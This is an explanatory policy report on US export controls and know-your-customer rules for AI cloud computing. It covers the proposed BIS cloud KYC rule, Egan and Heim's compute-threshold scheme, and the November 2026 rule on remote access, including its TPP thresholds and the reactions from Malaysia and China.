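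The comparison probably overstates the cost, since a bank's review covers more than the proposal's minimum checks. But 20 minutes is too little time to trace the owners of an unfamiliar foreign company. BIS refused to exempt small providers, because attackers could use those, but it let resellers adopt a larger provider's programme. That would have saved resellers the work of designing a programme, but they would still have had to check their customers.

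As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the reseller duties. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, so the department could still pursue the basic identity checks.

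### Egan and Heim's computing threshold

Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, three months before the Commerce Department's. They wanted detailed checks on very few customers. The checks would start at a threshold of total training operations, initially set at about the level of the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. They expected only a handful of models to reach it at first.

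Above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, check this information against government registries, and ask what the computing power was for. It would keep records of the customers it accepted and refused, and report those that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on the Entity List, funding from an unclear source, directors with ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.

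Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argued that a cloud provider can cut off access at any time and knows how much each customer uses, whereas a government can't take back an exported chip. They recommended requiring a licence only when a company on the Entity List wanted computing power above the threshold.

| | January 2024 proposal | Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | All foreign customers for rented infrastructure | US and foreign customers above a computing threshold |
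| Identity numbers | Not required | Required for key staff and beneficial owners |
| Reports to government | Large training runs by foreign customers | Customers matching a high-risk profile |
| Threshold | For training reports only, with details left to later rules | For the whole scheme, with regular reviews |

The government would also need enough staff and expertise to run the scheme. Egan and Heim proposed a new AI regulation unit in the Commerce Department, with spot checks, penalties large enough to deter violations and perhaps rewards for whistleblowers. BIS's small budget would be a problem here too, and Tan expects cloud companies to do most of the checking in practice.

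US policy has since kept a threshold but changed its purpose. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule applies only above a set amount of computing power, measured in total processing performance. This metric reflects the capacity of the chips rather than the operations in a training run, so the rule restricts access but does little to show the government which American companies are training the largest models. Tan still recommends audits of large renters above a computing threshold.

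### What billing records show

Suppose a customer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on rented H100s. At 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their advertised speed on average, the calculation is:

- Useful operations per chip per second: 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁴
- Useful operations per chip per hour: 4.0 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸
- Chip-hours needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 70 million
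- Time on 10,000 chips: 7,000 hours, or about 290 days

A cloud provider could hardly overlook a customer that used 70 million chip-hours, because the bill would be $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Providers charge by the hour and already know the type of chip, so they can estimate how much computation a customer uses without looking at the customer's data.

The estimate is rough because the bill doesn't show utilisation. The same 70 million hours would mean 5 × 10²⁵ operations at 20% utilisation and 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 60%. A reporting rule would need to set a standard utilisation assumption, or two providers could reach different conclusions about identical orders.

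Billing records also don't show what the customer is using the chips for. The customer could be training one large model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering questions from millions of chatbot users. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training run, so a customer could be billed for 10²⁶ operations and produce a model trained with only 2.5 × 10²⁵. They suggest looking at how the customer wants the chips connected, since this tends to differ between training and other uses. The provider can also ask the customer, but it can't easily check the answer, especially if it sells "confidential computing", which is designed to hide customers' data from the provider.

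A customer could avoid detection by splitting the work among cloud providers, much as people structure bank deposits to stay under reporting limits. If the customer rented 2,500 chips from each of four providers, each would see only a quarter of the total. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, but the customer's usage at each provider would be too low to trigger either.

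They reply that developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster because the chips have to exchange data quickly during training. This makes splitting a training run inconvenient but not impossible, and in 2026 Tan still listed splitting as a way to hide a large run.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on both. They also want official guidance on competition law, which may restrict such sharing between rivals. But the method would miss a customer who used a different shell company for each account, unless the providers had also identified the owner behind those companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to report their owners to FinCEN, due to start in January 2024, would help providers identify them. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies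 formed in the United States.

### Privacy, customers abroad and efficiency

Checking only customers who use computing power above a threshold would address much of the privacy objection. Egan and Heim's scheme would exempt ordinary customers, and it wouldn't give providers access to anyone's code or data. But a restricted company renting a modest number of chips would also escape the checks. Egan and Heim accept this, and they also accept that some specialised biology models raise weapons concerns without needing much computing power.

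The objection that customers would move abroad is harder to answer, because many of the relevant customers already use foreign providers. Tan cites reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. The January 2024 proposal did not count even the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies as US providers.

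Egan and Heim's answer was to persuade other countries to adopt the same checks, and to threaten to withhold chips if persuasion failed. Tan warns that foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the burden, though he says China has few to export for now. A rule that applied only to US cloud companies would probably lose them business without stopping many Chinese customers. The United States has more influence over foreign data centres that want to keep buying American chips, and both the November 2026 rule and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House, would cover them.

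A fixed threshold, set as a number of operations, goes out of date as efficiency improves. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Developers also keep using more computing power. Egan and Heim expected the requirements of the largest models to double every six to 12 months, an 8- to 64-fold increase over three years. A fixed threshold would therefore miss some capable models while covering a growing number of developers.

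Regular reviews could keep the threshold up to date. Egan and Heim would lower it as training became more efficient and raise it if society became better at managing the risks, but they give no formula for these changes, which leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement. The January 2024 proposal let the department change its technical conditions by publishing a notice. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that this would create binding duties without public comment. Allowing comments would be fairer to providers, but the threshold might be out of date again by the time the process finished.

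### Comparable duties outside the United States

The European Union places a related duty on developers instead of cloud companies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or about 7 million H100-hours on the assumptions above. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The draft that Egan and Heim discussed in 2023 had no such threshold.

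The European approach relies on the developer to report what it is doing, so the cloud company doesn't have to guess. But a developer may not come forward, and the cloud company's billing records could help reveal one that didn't.

Other governments had shown less interest when Egan and Heim reviewed their positions. Japan considered further AI regulation unnecessary, while Britain was studying whether to measure computing power but wanted to avoid burdening companies. The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. Egan and Heim hoped that countries would eventually set up a similar body for computing power, but governments do not appear to have done so.

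## Export licences for chips that are rented remotely

Since November 19, 2026, some data centres outside the United States have needed a US licence to rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had previously treated such rentals as outside its rules.

### Why renting was not an export

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, a foreign customer could run a program on an American server without this counting as an export, provided the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

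The position fits the ordinary meaning of an export, which is sending something abroad. The chips stay where they are while a cloud customer sends them data and instructions and gets results back. But the result can now be a trained AI model, which is much of what the chip controls are meant to keep out of reach.

INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, benefited from this gap. Because of the headquarters test, a seller would have needed a licence to supply those chips to INF Tech anywhere in the world. But an Indonesian company with no Chinese parent could import them without a licence and, under BIS's opinions, rent them to any customer.

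### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend US export controls to remote access. He told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026.

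As of mid-November, the bill had passed only the House. Senators were also pursuing bills to let Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China, ask the Commerce Department to track exported chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

The act would change the export control statute so that BIS could regulate renting a chip as well as delivering it. This is its main advantage over a BIS rule, and also the main reason to worry about its scope. Companies use controlled software and equipment over networks every day, so a general power over remote access could reach ordinary cloud services unless Congress or BIS limited it to something like large clusters of AI chips.

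### Who needs a licence

Before the Senate acted, BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. The rule restricts the chips according to how a data centre will use them, but does not declare renting to be an export. Wiley concludes that this narrows BIS's old position without fully overturning it.

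A company needs a licence to export or reexport advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese or other restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. The standard of knowledge is the same as for chip sales, and the headquarters test again determines which companies are restricted. Selat Compute would be restricted because its parent is in Shenzhen, even if it signed the rental contract in Kuala Lumpur.

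According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the control-list categories for advanced chips and for computers that contain them, related products classified elsewhere, and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove them from the control. A foreign product with only a little US content usually falls outside the EAR, but companies can't rely on that exception here if they know of the prohibited use.

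**A later change of customer.** Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese banks. The seller has no reason to expect Chinese customers, so the sale needs no licence under this rule. A year later the banks leave, and the data centre wants to rent 1,000 of the chips to Selat. The chips don't move, but Selat would get 15.8 million TPP, so the data centre would need a licence first. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

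BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial Selat would face if it tried to buy the same chips in Malaysia. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can cut off cloud access at any time, which supports the more lenient review.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what each user sees, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the data centre operator often can't observe. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model at night. The operator would have to rely on the customer's word or find a way to monitor how the chips are used.

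Data centres already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Shipments already on their way on November 19 have until December 21, 2026 to arrive, subject to conditions.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

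An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are faster. Each chip in a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72, performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore about 2,500 × 16 = 40,000, so 300 chips, or just over four full racks, reach the threshold.

| Chips rented to Chinese customers | TPP | Over the threshold? |
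|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at one site | 700 × 15,800 ≈ 11.1 million | No |
| 700 H100s at each of two separate sites | 11.1 million at each | No |
| 700 H100s at each of two linked sites | 1,400 × 15,800 ≈ 22.1 million | Yes |
| Four racks of 72 Blackwell chips | 288 × 40,000 ≈ 11.5 million | No |
| Five racks of 72 Blackwell chips | 360 × 40,000 = 14.4 million | Yes |
| INF Tech's reported 2,300 Blackwell chips | 2,300 × 40,000 = 92 million | Yes |

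INF Tech's reported cluster is nearly eight times the threshold. If the company still uses the cluster, the Indonesian data centre will need a licence to keep providing it after the February deadline.

The two-site cases depend on whether the data centres are "linked". According to Morrison Foerster, they are if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer with 700 H100s in Johor and 700 in Jakarta would be under the threshold at each site if the two worked independently, but over it if the operator ran them as one system.

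An operator could therefore stay below the threshold by keeping its sites apart, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. A customer couldn't easily train a single model across two separate clusters, but it could train a different model on each, or train on one and serve its users from the other.

BIS is less clear about how to treat several Chinese customers at one site. Its introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". A cautious operator would add up the customers' computing power. For example, two unrelated customers with 500 H100s each would have 7.9 million TPP apiece, which is under the threshold, but 15.8 million together.

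### The five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The separate licence requirement for the five high-risk countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) applies no matter who will use the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

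The five-country requirement does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. A US cloud company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a country licence. This exclusion does not cover the remote-access control, so the company would still need a licence if that data centre provided Chinese customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

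These requirements are much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied worldwide. Repealing that rule also removed several licence exceptions and the control-list category for AI model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of a provision that brings many foreign-made chips under the EAR because they are made with US technology.

### Data centres inside the United States

The remote-access control does not appear to cover data centres in the United States. The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and delivering chips from California to Virginia is none of these. BIS also describes its target as "overseas data centers", although it refers at one point to data centres "wherever located", which on its own could include those in the United States.

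A US cloud company may therefore need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer if the chips are in a data centre in Tokyo, but not if they are in Texas. The difference is partly justified because US investigators can obtain records more easily from a data centre in Texas than from one abroad. But they would first have to know about the customer, and the January 2024 proposal to make US cloud providers identify their foreign customers never took effect. The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS close this gap.

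### What data centres and chip sellers must find out

BIS's summary of the rule covers the duty to investigate customers' owners in one sentence, which calls for "robust due diligence" but doesn't specify documents, an ownership percentage or a way to verify customers' answers.

A chip exporter has to find out who owns the data centre it supplies and whether the centre has or expects large Chinese tenants. The data centre's operator has to know where its tenants and their ultimate parents are headquartered and how much computing power the restricted ones use. The operator also has to ask about resale, because the rule covers indirect access. If a Singapore reseller rented 1,000 H100s and resold all of that access to a laboratory in Beijing, the operator would need a licence once it knew about the resale.

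The ownership inquiry is broader than the licence test. If a Chinese investor held 20% of a Singapore company, the data centre would have to look into the stake, but the stake alone wouldn't make the investor the company's ultimate parent. The licence test also doesn't seem to cover a start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent, even if most of its engineers stay in Beijing.

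The January 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer of a US provider, however little the customer rented. The new rule instead bars companies from knowingly supplying restricted customers with computing power above a threshold without a licence. An independent data centre operator with 500 H100s can't reach the threshold, so it has little to check for this purpose. An operator with 50,000 has to be confident that its Chinese tenants use fewer than 760 in total, which may mean asking nearly every tenant who owns it.

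### Is the threshold in the right place?

A customer that stays under the threshold can still do a lot of training. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. Over a year, 759 of them would perform:

759 × 8,760 hours × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just short of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The licensing threshold therefore makes the largest training runs impractical without a licence, but a Chinese company could still train a fairly capable model at a single site. A lower threshold would cover more training runs but would also mean more licence applications and more customers to investigate.

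The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a week would be over it, while one that rented 750 for a year would be under it and could do almost 50 times as much computation. A limit in chip-hours would be a better measure of how much training a customer could do. But a data centre can apply the current threshold before signing a contract, without predicting how long the customer will stay.

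### Rentals before November 2026

BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster call these claims "contestable". This matters to operators because BIS can penalise them for past violations, whereas those that acted lawfully only have to comply with the new rule.

The 2009 and 2014 opinions give operators a strong argument that renting out computing power was lawful in itself. The opinions would help much less if the original delivery of the chips had needed a licence, for example because a Chinese company owned the data centre.

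A data centre that misses the 90-day deadline and keeps serving its Chinese customers would, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

### Enforcement and the Megaspeed case

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). BIS still has to administer the rule on its small budget.

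Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, ABC News reports. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies 17 months later, on November 24, 2026.

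Diplomatic caution, rather than a shortage of staff, may explain the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had acted late, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### Costs and reactions abroad

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. The figure dates from about two weeks after the rule took effect, and some of the delayed deals may resume. It doesn't measure lost sales of American chips, which other customers might buy instead. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them in overseas data centres.

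Malaysia has a lot to lose, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a property consultant who expects projects that rely on Chinese customers to struggle to raise money. An unnamed source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen", but also that operators book more electricity than they may need in order to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. Data centres that mainly serve social media and online shopping may lose less.

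China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry named a specific measure.

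Malaysia was more cooperative. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to comply (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026) and asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia told data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services.

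Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on December 1 that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States, but would not accept similar conditions on Chinese investors (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). His remarks were about chip manufacturing, so they are weak evidence of how far Malaysia will help police remote access.

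The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that on the same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysia couldn't enforce the controls without knowing who was importing the chips, and asked the United States for a list. The new country licences should give BIS the names of many future buyers, but not of the owners of chips that reached Malaysia without a licence before November. Washington would have to get those names from Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors.
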